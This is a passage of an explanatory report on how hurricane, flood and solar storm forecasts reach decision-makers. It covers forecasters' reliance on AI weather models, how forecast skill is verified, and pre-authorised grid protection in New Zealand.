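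In its technical discussions, the NHC is more open about relying on the model. Papin wrote that his track for Isaias leaned on DeepMind and on HCCA, an aid that combines several models and corrects their known biases, because these had predicted storm tracks best that year. The physics-based models predicted a track farther west. A day earlier, the official track had moved east but was still west of the DeepMind and HCCA tracks, according to EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026).

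Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida, on the evening of 9 October. The positions in Papin's forecast, written some 40 hours earlier, imply a landfall near the Alabama border, about 65 miles too far west but only about an hour late. Lowry reports that the conventional European and American ensembles were also too far west and at least a day late. The error in the official track did little harm to the hurricane warning, which stretched from Mississippi to the eastern edge of Bay County, Florida, with Destin well inside it. When independently built models disagree, warning all the coast where any of them shows a threat is a better use of the disagreement than drawing a line halfway between their tracks.

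### What the forecaster adds

The official forecast has a stronger record on wind speed. In the Atlantic in 2025, it had smaller errors than DeepMind at 12, 24, 96 and 120 hours. DeepMind had smaller errors from 36 to 60 hours, and they tied at 72. The gap was never more than 1.5 knots. The NHC's table shows DeepMind ahead at only three of the eight lead times, although Local 10 reported that it had beaten the official Atlantic wind speed forecasts for most periods. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecast was better at every lead time. By early September 2026, DeepMind and the official forecast were about level, and HCCA was ahead of both.

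The most dangerous errors occur when a storm strengthens suddenly. Forecasters define *rapid intensification* as a rise in a storm's maximum winds of at least 30 knots in 24 hours, which can turn a minimal hurricane into a major one overnight. To score these forecasts, Cangialosi and colleagues divide the number of correct predictions by the number of times rapid intensification was predicted, occurred, or both. If it occurred 20 times and forecasters predicted it 15 times, ten of them correctly, the score would be 10 out of 25, or 0.4. Official forecasts from 2023 to 2025 scored higher than the models forecasters had in real time, and caught more of the episodes. DeepMind's ensemble was the best guide to rapid intensification two to three days ahead in 2025, according to Local 10, but performed poorly at shorter range.

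At short range, forecasters have evidence that the model may lack. Just after the NHC published a forecast for Isaias on the night of 7 October, an instrument dropped from an aircraft measured winds of 76 knots near the surface. Forecasters upgraded Isaias to a hurricane within the hour. No model run started before the flight could have included that measurement. Under Lange's rule for deferring to AI, such evidence justifies departing from the model's forecast.

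Forecasters also need to know which parts of a model's output to trust. The European Centre's own AI model predicted storm tracks in 2025 better than its physics-based model did, but its wind forecasts were no better than a simple baseline built from past storms. *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* (Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models persistently underestimate storm strength. According to Local 10, the correction cut the errors of the Centre's model to about a third in tests on 2025 storms, but it does not yet apply to the ensemble. DeepMind largely avoided the problem by training its model on recorded hurricane wind speeds as well as weather maps. A forecaster who knows this can defer to the European AI model on a storm's track while disregarding its intensity forecast.

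When Hurricane Melissa approached Jamaica in October 2025, forecasters had to decide how much weight to give DeepMind's model, which was in its first season. The GFS wrongly showed the storm curving away before it reached the island, and a plain average of all the models would also have shifted the track away. DeepMind's model predicted that Melissa would strengthen rapidly and hit Jamaica, which helped the NHC warn people early, according to Google DeepMind. Hogsett, in the National Weather Service interview, agreed that the AI models had identified the likely track and intensity very early. Melissa struck on 28 October and killed 45 people in Jamaica, according to The Watchers' *Post-season NHC report finds Melissa tied for strongest Atlantic hurricane*, and nobody can know how many more would have died after a later warning. Hogsett also said that the traditional models had done better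 in other storms, so the scores for the whole season are a better reason to trust the model than Melissa alone.

Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, that some meteorologists remain uneasy because they can't tell why the model is right. For ordinary storms, a long record of good forecast scores can justify trusting a model even if forecasters can't explain how it works.

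### When a steady forecast is worth an error

Models can shift sharply from one run to the next, but forecasters usually move the official track more gradually. Local 10 reports that the NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy to keep the track steady, because officials find it hard to plan around a forecast that jumps every six hours.

Hurricane Lowell, which brushed the Hawaiian islands of Kauai and Niihau in September 2026, illustrates this trade-off. In the 72 hours before its closest approach, the storm's track shifted well to the east, which suddenly put the islands at risk of a direct hit. DeepMind's model had much smaller track errors than the official forecast over the storm as a whole. But its predictions of where Lowell would pass Hawaii swung back and forth, while the official ones moved steadily east, and Franklin judged that the official forecast had settled on the right track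 sooner. These findings can both be true because the average covers every forecast during the storm's life, while people on Kauai mainly needed to know how close it would come to them.

Holding back can sometimes make a forecast more accurate. Suppose the newest run of a model is typically off by 50 miles and the run before it by 60. If their errors are independent, the best estimate gives the newest run 59 percent of the weight and the older one 41 percent, and it is typically off by only 38 miles. A forecaster who moves a little over halfway to the new position is then steadier and more accurate than one who moves all the way. But successive runs of the same model share its flaws and much of their data, so their errors tend to be correlated. With *s* for the newest run's typical error, *t* for the older run's and *r* for the correlation between them, the best weight on the older run is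 (*s*² − *rst*) / (*s*² + *t*² − 2*rst*). In this example, that weight falls to zero when *r* reaches 0.83. If *r* is higher, the forecast gets less accurate on average the more the forecaster holds back.

The NHC could check its archive to see which case is typical. If its official forecast tracks often shift in the same direction several times in a row, forecasters could have predicted their next revision and should have moved the track further the first time. Lowell's steady eastward shift fits this pattern, but a single storm can produce it by chance.

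A steady forecast may help people who have to act on it. Suppose a county plans to evacuate at a 10 percent chance of flooding, and four successive runs give 12, 7, 13 and 8 percent. If it followed the plan literally, it would order an evacuation, cancel it, order it again and cancel it again. The county can prevent this by changing its own rule, for example by ordering people out at 10 percent and calling them back only below 3. The forecast can then stay as accurate as possible for everyone else. A power company that can move its repair crews cheaply would rather know about a shift in the storm's track at once, and a forecaster who smooths the track for the county hides that shift from the company.

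So giving up accuracy is easiest to justify when the audience has no such rule, as with families watching a map on television, and when there is time to wait for another run. Waiting six hours to see whether a shift in the forecast lasts does little harm five days before landfall, but it uses up half of an official's 12-hour review window.

The evidence that steady forecasts are valuable is weaker than forecasters' confidence suggests. Cangialosi and colleagues found that official forecasts four and five days ahead were steadier than those of the leading physics-based models and the consensus aids. They did not measure whether officials made better decisions with those forecasts, and their comparison did not include DeepMind's model. Lowry praises the consistency of DeepMind's forecasts for Isaias, citing a score from HurriLab, the weather company Hogsett founded after leaving the NHC. That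 score is higher when forecasts made at the same time agree closely, so it does not show that the model held steady from one cycle to the next.

### From the warning to the people in its path

Even with an accurate track, a county does not know which streets will flood. The NHC's director, Michael Brennan, told Meszaros that forecasters use their expertise to translate the hurricane forecast into the hazards people need to pay attention to. The cone on the forecast map conveys very little about those hazards, because it shows only the likely path of the storm's centre. The NHC sizes the cone so that two-thirds of its track errors from the previous five years would fall inside, so a storm's centre should stray outside about a third of the time. The cone has the same width for every storm in an ocean basin that season, however uncertain the forecast for a particular storm is. These limits made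 it a poor guide to the surge in Lee County.

Even a clear warning about the right hazard cannot protect people if it doesn't reach them in time. At 1:14 am on 4 July 2025, the National Weather Service issued a flash flood warning for part of Kerr County, Texas, where summer camps and cabins line the Guadalupe River. At 4:03 am it declared a flash flood emergency, its most serious category. At 4:22 am a firefighter asked the county's dispatchers to send residents a phone alert, and a dispatcher replied that a supervisor had to approve it. Some residents reported receiving that alert about an hour later, and others only after 10 am. The county's emergency management coordinator later told state legislators that he had been ill and asleep that night. The flood killed more than 100 people in the county.

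The Weather Service had also sent alerts to phones, so the county's message was not the only possible warning. Many people were asleep or had no signal, and it is impossible to say how many an earlier county alert would have reached. But more than three hours passed between the first flash flood warning and the firefighter's request. Lee County's officials used up their review window debating, while much of Kerr County's passed before anyone asked the dispatchers to act. A more accurate flood model might have given the county more lead time, but the delay after 4:22 am came from waiting for permission to send the alert. A standing order to send it whenever the Weather Service declares an emergency would have removed that wait and kept a person responsible for the rule.

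Some emergency managers now use chatbots to help produce public warnings. *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) describes a county emergency manager in Alabama who wanted people to take the risk from Isaias seriously. He had a chatbot make a graphic showing where the storm might hit the coast with a "sting jet", a narrow stream of very strong wind, and published it, but the graphic was wrong. The details are third-hand, since Bittle heard them from Laura Myers, who directs a public safety centre at the University of Alabama, and she had heard them from a meteorologist. Myers and most other experts think such use is already widespread in state and local agencies, although most agencies forbid it.

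Bittle notes that emergency managers often write in jargon and leave out information the public needs. A chatbot can probably turn a technical warning into plain English in seconds, while a tired official working overnight may do it badly or not at all.

The Alabama manager went further by using the chatbot for the forecast as well as the presentation. The NHC had months of scores for DeepMind's model when Papin relied on it, but nobody had tested the chatbot's ability to predict wind. Readers of the graphic could not tell the difference because it came from the same office as the county's genuine warnings.

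To avoid this risk, an office can give the chatbot the official warning and ask it only to reword the text. The person who approves the message can then check the hazard, place, time and instructions against the official warning. If the draft mentions a danger that the warning does not, the approver should delete that claim or ask the forecasters about it before sending the message. This check requires no knowledge of meteorology and takes a minute or two, so it is feasible even when a flash flood leaves little time for review.

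## How solar storm warnings reach power grid operators

Solar storm forecasters can see a storm leave the Sun, but they cannot measure its most important property until it is less than an hour from Earth. Grid operators therefore get an early warning based largely on judgement, and measurements only later. They have to decide how much to do in response to the early warning alone.

### From the Sun to a transformer

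A *coronal mass ejection* is a cloud of electrically charged gas that bursts from the Sun, carrying its own magnetic field, and usually reaches Earth in one to three days. When it arrives, it disturbs Earth's magnetic field, and the change creates an electric field in the ground. This electric field drives current along long power lines, through the transformers at their ends and back through the ground. A field of 2 volts per kilometre along a 200-kilometre line produces 400 volts, which drives 80 amps through a total resistance of 5 ohms.

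Transformers work with current that reverses 50 or 60 times a second, while the storm's current is nearly steady. This steady current magnetises a transformer's iron core so strongly in one direction that the core saturates for part of every cycle. The transformer then heats up, distorts the current it passes on and draws more reactive power, which a grid needs to hold its voltage steady. In March 1989 a solar storm blacked out Quebec. Olson (2026) warns in *Monitoring Space Weather Effects on the North American Grid* that these currents can peak in many places at once and so affect voltages across a wide area. Olson works for the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces reliability rules for the grid.

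### Watch, warning and alert

The US Space Weather Prediction Center (SWPC), part of the weather agency NOAA, described its procedure in slides for NARUC (2026), the association of US state utility regulators. The procedure starts with images from a coronagraph, a telescope that blocks the Sun's disc to reveal the faint cloud beside it. Forecasters estimate the cloud's shape, speed and direction, a step that SWPC calls very subjective, and enter the estimates into a physics-based model, WSA-Enlil. They run the model several times for each cloud, choose the most likely result and may adjust the arrival time themselves. If they expect a storm, they issue a *watch* at a level from G1 (minor) to G5 (extreme).

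The images don't show the strength or direction of the magnetic field inside the cloud. A field that points south, opposite to Earth's own, transfers far more energy than one that points north, so if two clouds look alike, one can still produce a severe storm and the other a weak one.

The arrival time is uncertain too. Space Daily's *NASA’s ensemble forecast named the minute an August solar eruption would reach* (2026) describes a forecast that predicted the arrival correctly to the minute but had an uncertainty window of 22 hours. If every minute in that window had been equally likely, the chance of naming the right one would have been 1 in 1,320. An operator planning staff shifts should therefore use the 22-hour window rather than the predicted minute.

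SWPC can issue a *warning* once the cloud reaches spacecraft about 1 million miles from Earth, which measure its speed and magnetic field. Shawn Dahl, SWPC's service coordinator, said in Gizmodo's *The U.S. Just Ran a Solar Storm Emergency Drill* that forecasters never know what a cloud is composed of before then. For strong storms, the warning typically leaves 15 to 45 minutes, depending on the cloud's speed. A cloud travelling at 600 kilometres per second covers the remaining distance in about 45 minutes, and one travelling at 1,800 takes about 15. The most violent storms tend to come from fast clouds, so operators are likely to have less time to check a warning when they need it most.

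Finally, magnetometers at eight ground observatories measure the disturbance itself, and SWPC issues an *alert* when it reaches a set level. The levels are based on the Kp index, a single number from 0 to 9 for the whole planet. G1 starts at Kp 5 and G5 at Kp 9.

For a G1 or G2 storm, SWPC phones two grid organisations, in Wisconsin and New York. For a G3 warning, or an alert at G3 or above, it must open a NERC hotline to all reliability coordinators, the organisations that oversee the grid across whole regions. At G4 it also notifies the federal emergency agency. These rules don't require a hotline call for a watch, but SWPC forecasters have been making one for watches at G4 and above.

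### Six hours' notice in May 2024

On 10 May 2024, several clouds of solar material struck Earth and caused the first G5 storm since 2003. SWPC opened the hotline six hours before the storm began, according to NERC's *May 2024 Geomagnetic Disturbance Event* (2024). A spacecraft measurement usually gives 15 to 45 minutes' notice.

Operators used the time to schedule extra generation, cancel some maintenance on transmission lines and watch their equipment more closely. Many had never handled a storm like it, as ReliabilityFirst's *Preparing for geomagnetic storms* pointed out, but NERC's rules already required them to have a plan. NERC's *May 2024 Geomagnetic Disturbance Event Review Plan* (2024) says that the grid stayed stable through three days of G3 to G5 conditions. Olson reports that it served all connected customers, although induced currents exceeded 90 amps in five of NERC's six regions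 and were the highest in a database going back to 2013.

NERC's review lists five equipment events. Two pieces of voltage-support equipment, one generator and one overvoltage protection device went out of service, and operators reduced the output of another generator. Elsewhere, operators responded to alarms for hot transformer oil by monitoring the equipment or rerouting power. Hatch (2024), in *System Operations Subcommittee Update*, counted three geomagnetic disturbance warnings and one geomagnetic disturbance action that month at PJM, the largest US grid operator.

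The operators in effect divided their response into two stages. Postponing maintenance costs little and is easy to reverse, so under the cost-loss rule it can be worth doing even when a severe storm is unlikely. Cutting a generator's output or disconnecting a transformer costs more and can leave the grid with less in reserve. Operators reduced generation where currents measured at the transformer had passed a limit, so they did not have to rely on the forecast alone. New Zealand's grid operator went further and switched lines out of service under a plan it had already prepared.

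SWPC has since given early notice of four more storms:

| Storm | Level | Notice to grid coordinators |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | G5 | 6 hours |
| October 2024 | G4 | Nearly 24 hours |
| 31 May to 1 June 2025 | G4 | 10 hours |
| 11 to 12 November 2025 | G4 | 3 to 4 hours |
| 19 to 20 January 2026 | G4 | 6 hours |

The advance notice has not grown steadily longer, and five storms would be too few to establish a trend. NERC thanked SWPC for the January call because it came during a cold spell. SWPC's list contains only storms that arrived, so to judge the early calls, operators would also need to know how often SWPC issued a G4 watch and the storm did not arrive.

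It is also hard to tell how much the six hours of notice helped in May 2024. Olson says the early notice let operators take more precautions, but nobody knows what would have happened without them. The electric field in the ground peaked at 10.4 volts per kilometre, compared with about 14.7 in 1989, so the grid may have had some margin. The November 2025 storm offers a rough comparison. At one Midwestern monitor, the peak currents in both storms ranked among the region's three highest, and operators had little more than half as much notice in November. NERC received no reports of storm-related equipment outages for 2025. This is some reason to think three or four hours can be enough, although one monitor can't show how strong the currents were across the continent.

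The early call is still a sensible use of human discretion. Forecasters noticed that their rules made operators wait for a measurement, even though operators could take useful steps without one. SWPC could now require the call for every G4 watch, so that it no longer depends on who is on shift.

### How good the forecasters are

A watch depends heavily on the forecasters' judgement. Sharpe and Murray (2018), in *Verification of Space Weather Forecasts issued by the Met Office*, found that the UK's forecasters generally over-forecast geomagnetic storms between April 2015 and October 2016. SWPC has a much longer record of forecasting solar flares, which are bursts of radiation that reach Earth in about eight minutes, disrupt radio and endanger astronauts. Flares often accompany coronal mass ejections, but a good flare forecaster may still misjudge an ejection's path, so the record is only indirect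 evidence about warnings to the grid.

Forecasters at SWPC and the Met Office both start by classifying each group of sunspots by its appearance and looking up how often groups of that type have flared. If the groups have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, the chance of at least one flare is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…, assuming that they flare independently. On 18 April 2016, the Met Office gave one group a 34 percent chance of an M-class flare, the second-strongest class, and another group a 12 percent chance. The combined chance was 42 percent. The forecaster lowered this to 30 percent because the larger group was decaying, but that was still above the previous forecast of 20 percent because the same group had just produced a strong flare.

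Camporeale and Berger (2025), in *Verification of the NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center solar flare forecast (1998-2024)*, tested whether SWPC's version of this process beats very simple methods. They scored the forecasts on 9,828 days. At least one M-class flare occurred on 21 percent of those days, and at least one X-class flare, the strongest kind, on 2.6 percent. The simplest method was *persistence*, which predicts that tomorrow will be like today. Three others used only the sunspot number and the number of days since the last flare, and the researchers retrained these monthly on past data alone. They also averaged the simple methods' forecasts.

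The researchers first counted any forecast of at least 50 percent as a "yes". On the score that hurricane forecasters use for rapid intensification, SWPC and persistence both got 0.40 for M-class flares a day ahead, and the average of the simple methods got 0.41. For X-class flares, SWPC did worse than persistence, scoring 0.07 against 0.12. They then gave each method the threshold that maximised its *true skill statistic*, which is the share of flare days caught minus the share of quiet days with a false alarm. The table shows how much this changed the results for X-class flares a day ahead.

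| Method | Flare days caught, 50% threshold | Warnings that were false, 50% threshold | Flare days caught, tuned threshold | Warnings that were false, tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWPC | 8% | 61% | 93% | 93% |
| Persistence | 21% | 79% | 21% | 79% |
| Average of simple methods | 18% | 81% | 84% | 95% |

With tuned thresholds, SWPC had the best true skill statistic for both flare classes. It scored 0.58 for M-class flares and 0.61 for X-class flares, compared with 0.56 and 0.45 for the average of the simple methods. It was also best at ranking days by risk. Camporeale and Berger still conclude that SWPC does not outperform the baselines, partly because so many of its warnings are false.

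Whether that is fair depends on the user. A 50 percent threshold suits someone whose protection costs half as much as the loss it prevents. Most X-class warnings at that threshold were false, whether they came from SWPC or from persistence, so this user would do best to ignore both. For a user whose protection costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 20, never protecting would cost about 5,100 units over the whole period, and following persistence would cost about 4,300. Acting whenever SWPC gave a probability of at least 5 percent would cost about 3,600, including false alarms. None of the simple methods would cost less than about 4,300 at its tuned threshold, though a threshold chosen for this user might improve them.

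A well-calibrated forecast should have low thresholds for this score, although Camporeale and Berger treat SWPC's low tuned thresholds, 20 percent for M-class and 5 percent for X-class flares, as a sign of poor calibration. Let *b* be the share of days with a flare. Warning on a day with flare probability *p* raises the share of flare days caught in proportion to *p*/*b*, and the share of quiet days with a false alarm in proportion to (1 − *p*)/(1 − *b*). The warning improves the score whenever *p* is greater than *b*, so the best thresholds should be near 21 percent for M-class flares and 2.6 percent for X-class flares.

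Camporeale and Berger's other criticisms are harder to answer. When SWPC gave an 80 percent chance of an M-class flare three days ahead, one occurred only about 60 percent of the time. In the three days after an X-class flare, the 5 percent threshold marked just 38 of 614 quiet days as safe, which is nearly useless to someone planning a spacewalk. A Dutch defence ministry representative told one of the researchers that the ministry routinely used the forecasts and assumed somebody regularly verified them. The last comprehensive check they could find covered 1996 to 2008.

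### Why other studies favour the human

Murray, Bingham and colleagues compared 1,489 forecasts of M-class solar flares before and after human editing in *Flare forecasting at the Met Office Space Weather Operations Centre* (2017). After editing, a randomly chosen period with a flare had a higher forecast probability than a randomly chosen period without one 92 percent of the time, up from 83 percent. Editing also cut the Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities, from 0.090 to 0.060.

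The unedited model was a weak starting point, however. Someone who knew the year's flare rate in advance and issued it as the probability every time would have scored 0.086, slightly better than the model. The forecasters did improve on a poor model, but they might add less to a good one. In a separate, longer set of Met Office forecasts, skill declined with lead time, and forecasts for four days ahead were slightly worse than a constant forecast. Forecasters had no model output for the later days and relied mainly on intuition.

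SWPC's forecasters had also beaten their look-up table in the earlier check, Crown's *Validation of the NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center's Solar Flare Forecasting Look-Up* (2012). For individual sunspot groups, the forecasters caught 49 percent of X-class events and the table caught 25 percent. Crown counted any forecast probability above 25 percent as a "yes" for X-class flares, while Camporeale and Berger used a 50 percent threshold, which helps explain why the forecasters look so much better in Crown's check. Years of experience made almost no difference to the forecasters' scores.

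*A Comparison of Flare Forecasting Methods. III* (Leka, Park and colleagues, 2019) compared operational systems from several countries on forecasts for 2016 and 2017. The four with a human forecaster did slightly better, but the researchers call the trends weak. All four also considered recent flares and whether sunspot groups were growing, which most of the automated systems did not, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the human forecaster from the effect of that information.

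Recent flares probably explain much of the disagreement. A look-up table based on the appearance of sunspots ignores what happened yesterday, so a forecaster who remembers yesterday will beat it. A persistence forecast also uses yesterday's flares and takes almost no effort. Forecasters clearly improve on the tool they start with, but it is less clear that they improve much on the best simple method. Camporeale and Berger recommend giving forecasters the simple methods alongside better ones and keeping a person to interpret the results. That seems right, provided that SWPC scores the combined forecast before and after the forecaster edits it.

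### Where machine learning has reached

Some automated flare forecasting is already routine. By 2017, Australia's Bureau of Meteorology was using logistic regression, a simple statistical learning method, to update its flare probabilities every six hours. Leka and colleagues found only a slight advantage for systems that used such methods. SWPC's 2026 description of its warnings to the grid mentions WSA-Enlil and the forecasters but no machine learning.

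The better-known AI models come from research, including Surya, which NASA and IBM released in August 2025 as an open model for scientists. They trained it on nine years of images from a solar observatory and reported that it classified flares 16 percent more accurately than earlier methods and could predict them up to two hours ahead. This could help radio users, but grid operators need to know about the magnetic field inside a cloud of solar material that may still be two days away, which a better flare forecast does not provide.

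DAGGER, a model that a NASA-backed team presented in 2023, is closer to what grid operators need. It uses spacecraft measurements of the solar wind to predict magnetic disturbances around the world 30 minutes ahead, and does so in less than a second. The spacecraft's position still limits how early DAGGER can give a warning, because the cloud has to reach the spacecraft first. But it could give separate predictions for Minnesota and Georgia, which get the same number from a Kp warning. In Britain, a government research programme called SWIMMR has worked to turn research models into tools for Met Office forecasters, including models of the currents that storms induce in the British grid.

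AI has not yet improved solar storm forecasts as much as it has improved hurricane track forecasts. Hurricane models are trained on thousands of storms and start from a detailed snapshot of the atmosphere. But very few instruments measure the space between the Sun and Earth, and extreme solar storms are decades apart. A spacecraft that measured clouds of solar plasma farther from Earth might help grid operators more than a better model would.

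### One scale for every user

Relying on a single planetary index, Kp, also limits how useful a correct forecast can be. Kp stops at 9, so the storms of May 2024 and March 1989 both rate G5, although the electric field in the ground was about 40 percent stronger in 1989. That field depends on latitude and the rock deep below, and Kp doesn't account for location. After a May 2024 solar storm exercise involving more than thirty US government departments and agencies, Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory's *Space Weather TTX Report Summary* (2025) concluded that notifications need to describe the likely effects on infrastructure.

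A solar storm with a low rating can still destroy satellites. On 3 February 2022, SpaceX launched 49 Starlink satellites into a temporary orbit only about 210 kilometres up. A G1 storm, the lowest level on the geomagnetic storm scale, heated the upper atmosphere and made it expand. SpaceX reported up to 50 percent more drag than on earlier launches, and 38 of the satellites fell back and burned up.

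"Minor" was a correct description of the magnetic disturbance, and most satellites, which fly much higher, were unharmed. But the risk to these satellites depended on air density at 210 kilometres, which a G level does not measure. Waiting a few days would probably have cost the company far less than losing 38 satellites, so it had reason to set a much lower threshold than other users of the same forecast. An operator who relies on a general scale also accepts someone else's view of which effects matter. To avoid this, each user has to work out in advance what a given level would do to their own equipment.

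*GIC–Related Observations During the May 2024 Geomagnetic Storm in the United States* (2025) compiled measurements of geomagnetically induced currents from 47 sites and compared models with measurements. Olson reports that utilities' models agreed well with the currents measured in that storm, though NERC still has to check more areas. An operator with a reliable forecast of the local electric field could therefore estimate which transformers are at risk instead of guessing from a Kp number.

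The Space Weather Prediction Center (SWPC) tested forecasts of this kind with grid operators in Boulder, Colorado, in August 2026. Its *2026 Bulk Electric System Testbed Exercise* (2026) describes a plan for two identical sessions of two and a half days for US and Canadian operators. The prototypes included regional maps of the electric field, probabilities for a storm's intensity, arrival times with confidence intervals, and an index without an upper limit. SWPC also wanted to develop a formal all-clear, since an operator who has cancelled maintenance needs to know when to resume it. One aim was to find out whether people understood the products without explanation and made better decisions with them under time pressure.

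The Space Weather Prediction Center had published no results from its 2026 sessions by early December 2026, and the design may make any results hard to interpret. The agenda consists largely of group discussions around replays of the March 1989 and May 2024 storms, with no comparison group using the current products. Discussion can reveal that a map is confusing, but people may like a product that does not improve their decisions. Participants also knew that both storms had turned out to be extreme, so they had little reason to doubt the forecasts. A harder test would include a G4 (severe) storm watch that was not followed by a severe storm, hide which storm the operators were replaying, and record what they did with each version of the forecast.

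## Actions approved before the emergency

When the solar storm of May 2024 reached New Zealand, control room staff already had a list of power lines to disconnect. Engineers and university researchers had drawn it up in August 2022 and tested it on computer models, and the grid operator had decided how severe a storm had to be before staff used it. With pre-authorisation, people still make the decision, but they make it before the emergency, when they have time to think it through.

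### Deciding early

Planners first model the hazard to learn where and how quickly it does harm. They choose an action that would reduce the harm and check its other effects. Then they set the trigger, name who may start the action and who may stop it, and train the staff who will carry it out. After each use, they review the result and revise the plan.

Suppose a flood reaches a riverside town six hours after heavy rain upstream, and clearing the riverside takes four hours. Officials then have two hours to decide whether to evacuate, and if the rain falls at midnight, they could easily spend that time trying to reach each other. If the mayor has already approved evacuation at a certain river level, the duty officer only has to confirm that the gauge is working and the road out is open. That might take ten minutes, which gives residents almost two more hours to leave. Approving the evacuation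 months earlier also gives the mayor time to ask nursing homes how a needless move would affect the people in their care.

The drawback is that the mayor decided without knowing anything about this particular flood. The trigger has to make up for that, so it is usually the hardest part of the plan to get right.

### Choosing the lines

A solar storm in November 2001 damaged a transformer in Dunedin, New Zealand, beyond repair. Transpower, which owns and operates the country's transmission grid, then wrote a plan to disconnect four lines and a transformer in the lower South Island. Disconnecting one of two parallel lines raises the resistance of the route, so less of a storm's current reaches the transformers at either end.

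*Geomagnetically Induced Current Mitigation in New Zealand* (Mac Manus, 2023) describes the trigger for that plan. Sensors at several widely separated transformers had to show more than 9 amps of direct current for 15 minutes, and the US forecasters at SWPC had to have reported or predicted a storm of at least Kp 6. Staff also had to rule out other causes of the current. They could act sooner if a transformer overheated in an area where several current alarms had lasted more than five minutes.

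Transpower had planned for a repeat of the 2001 storm. When researchers simulated nine extreme storms, they found 44 to 115 transformers at risk of damage, spread across the whole country. Their first national plan was to disconnect 121 lines, one wherever two or more ran in parallel. In the model, this reduced the storm current or left it unchanged at 80 of 85 substations. Transpower rejected the plan because a grid with so few spare lines could fail after an ordinary fault.

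The researchers then went to Transpower's simulation room. Whenever someone proposed disconnecting a line, the operators used their model to check that the grid stayed stable, and the researchers used theirs to check that the storm current fell. Some of the lines they chose were the only direct link between two substations, and the researchers would never have considered removing those on their own. The final plan disconnects 24 lines and one winding of a transformer. In the simulated storms, it cut the total storm current by 16 percent and reduced it at 27 of the 30 transformers most at risk. Making the plan required two groups of specialists and two models, and they could not have done it during a storm.

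### The first use

Transpower trained its control room staff and put the plan into operation in mid-2023. The trigger for the full national plan was a G5 storm.

The storm began at about 5 am New Zealand time on Saturday 11 May 2024, according to Mac Manus, Rodger and colleagues in *Implementing Geomagnetically Induced Currents Mitigation During the May 2024 “Gannon” G5 Storm*. At 5:28 am a transformer in South Dunedin shut down, probably because of deposits that had built up inside it rather than the storm. SWPC reported a G4 storm 16 minutes later. At about 9 am Transpower declared a grid emergency and started the South Island part of the plan without waiting for G5. Staff finished the switching by 9:17.

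The storm crossed the G5 threshold at 10:54 am, but SWPC's email did not reach New Zealand until 11:43. Transpower declared a G5 emergency at 12:01 pm and disconnected the North Island lines between 12:03 and 12:13. Of the 79 minutes between the threshold crossing and the last disconnection, 49 passed before the email arrived.

Transpower was lucky that the delay did no harm. The strongest magnetic disturbance at the two North Island measuring stations came at 10:37 am, before the storm reached G5, and it was fairly weak. The largest surges hit the South Island that night, more than eight hours after staff had finished switching. Transpower measures storm current at its own transformers, so it could also use those readings to start the national plan, as it did under the old procedure, instead of relying on an email from abroad.

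Staff adjusted the list, which the plan allows for lines already out for maintenance, and took 18 circuits out of service, according to Energy Excellence Awards' *AWARDS FINALIST* (2026). On Sunday lines were still out at places from Manapouri in the far south to Huntly in the north, 1News' *Solar storm* (2024) reported. By Monday Transpower had restored every circuit, and no customer had lost power (Transpower, 2024).

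### How much the plan helped

The largest current at any transformer was about 113 amps, at the Halfway Bush substation in Dunedin. This was more than twice the previous New Zealand record. Mac Manus and colleagues compare it with a peak of about 200 amps that their model gives for the same storm without the plan. But these figures are for two different transformers. The 200 amps is for Halfway Bush's transformer 3, where the measured peak was 99 amps. The model's results for that transformer give a fairer comparison:

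| Modelled peak at transformer 3 | South Dunedin transformer working | South Dunedin transformer out |
|---|---|---|
| With the plan | 51 amps | 102 amps |
| Without the plan | 140 amps | 200 amps |

By this estimate, the plan halved the current, more than offsetting the extra current that the loss of the South Dunedin transformer had pushed towards Halfway Bush.

The benefit can only be estimated with a model, because nobody can observe the same storm both with and without the plan. The model seems reliable at transformer 3, where it gives a one-minute peak of 66.7 amps and the sensor recorded 64.8. (The table shows four-second peaks, which the researchers estimated by scaling up the one-minute results.) At Invercargill, farther south, the model greatly overestimated the current. The modelled case with the plan also includes lines that were out of service for other reasons, such as maintenance,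 so some of the reduction may not be due to the plan.

The plan also shifts some current between substations. In the model, the current fell by an average of 12 amps at 30 substations and rose by an average of 3 amps at 14, most of which had little current to begin with. If the model is right, the reductions are worth the increases. However, the model doesn't predict whether equipment will break down, and nobody knows whether 200 amps would have destroyed the transformer. North American operators also kept every customer supplied through the same storm, so the absence of power cuts in New Zealand is weak evidence that the plan was needed.

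Transpower used the South Island measures again on 12 November 2025, during a G4 storm. It removed three circuits and one transformer from service, according to the Electricity Authority's *Space weather and the power system*. Transpower's *Space weather event passes* (2025) says that it restored the lines by the next day and that customers noticed nothing. Transpower had also taken lines out for a G4 storm in January 2025. An action that causes so little disruption and is so easy to reverse can have a low threshold for use, and each use gives the staff practice.

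This would not be enough in a much larger storm. Girgis (2026) puts the May 2024 storm at about a tenth of Transpower's worst case, which could drive 1,234 amps through a transformer in South Dunedin. In such a storm, two transformers would need devices that block the current, or operators would have to take them out of service beforehand. Staff cannot tell from a G5 alert when to do that, because G5 is the highest level on the scale.

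Matt Copland, Transpower's head of grid and system operations, told Engineering New Zealand that a satellite's warning of the fastest storms leaves too little time to carry out a response. Transpower therefore has to assume the worst and prepare the grid before the storm reaches the satellite. The switching took only about ten minutes on each island, so the problem is probably the slower steps, such as arranging for companies to use less power. The Electricity Authority's *Industry Exercise 2026* (2026) describes a rehearsal in May 2026 for a storm five to seven times as powerful as the one in 2024. Afterwards, participants wanted to review their triggers for reducing or disconnecting generation.

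### Aid that starts with a forecast

Humanitarian agencies use pre-authorisation to pay for help before a disaster, which they call *anticipatory action*. According to ReliefWeb's *Guidance* (2025), it works best when agencies have agreed on the activities, the trigger and the money beforehand. The Red Cross mainly uses *early action protocols*, each of which commits a stated sum that is released when a trigger is met (Climate Centre, *WorldMetDay Red Cross Red Crescent announces major report on making early action*, 2026). Many UN plans draw on CERF, the UN's central emergency fund.

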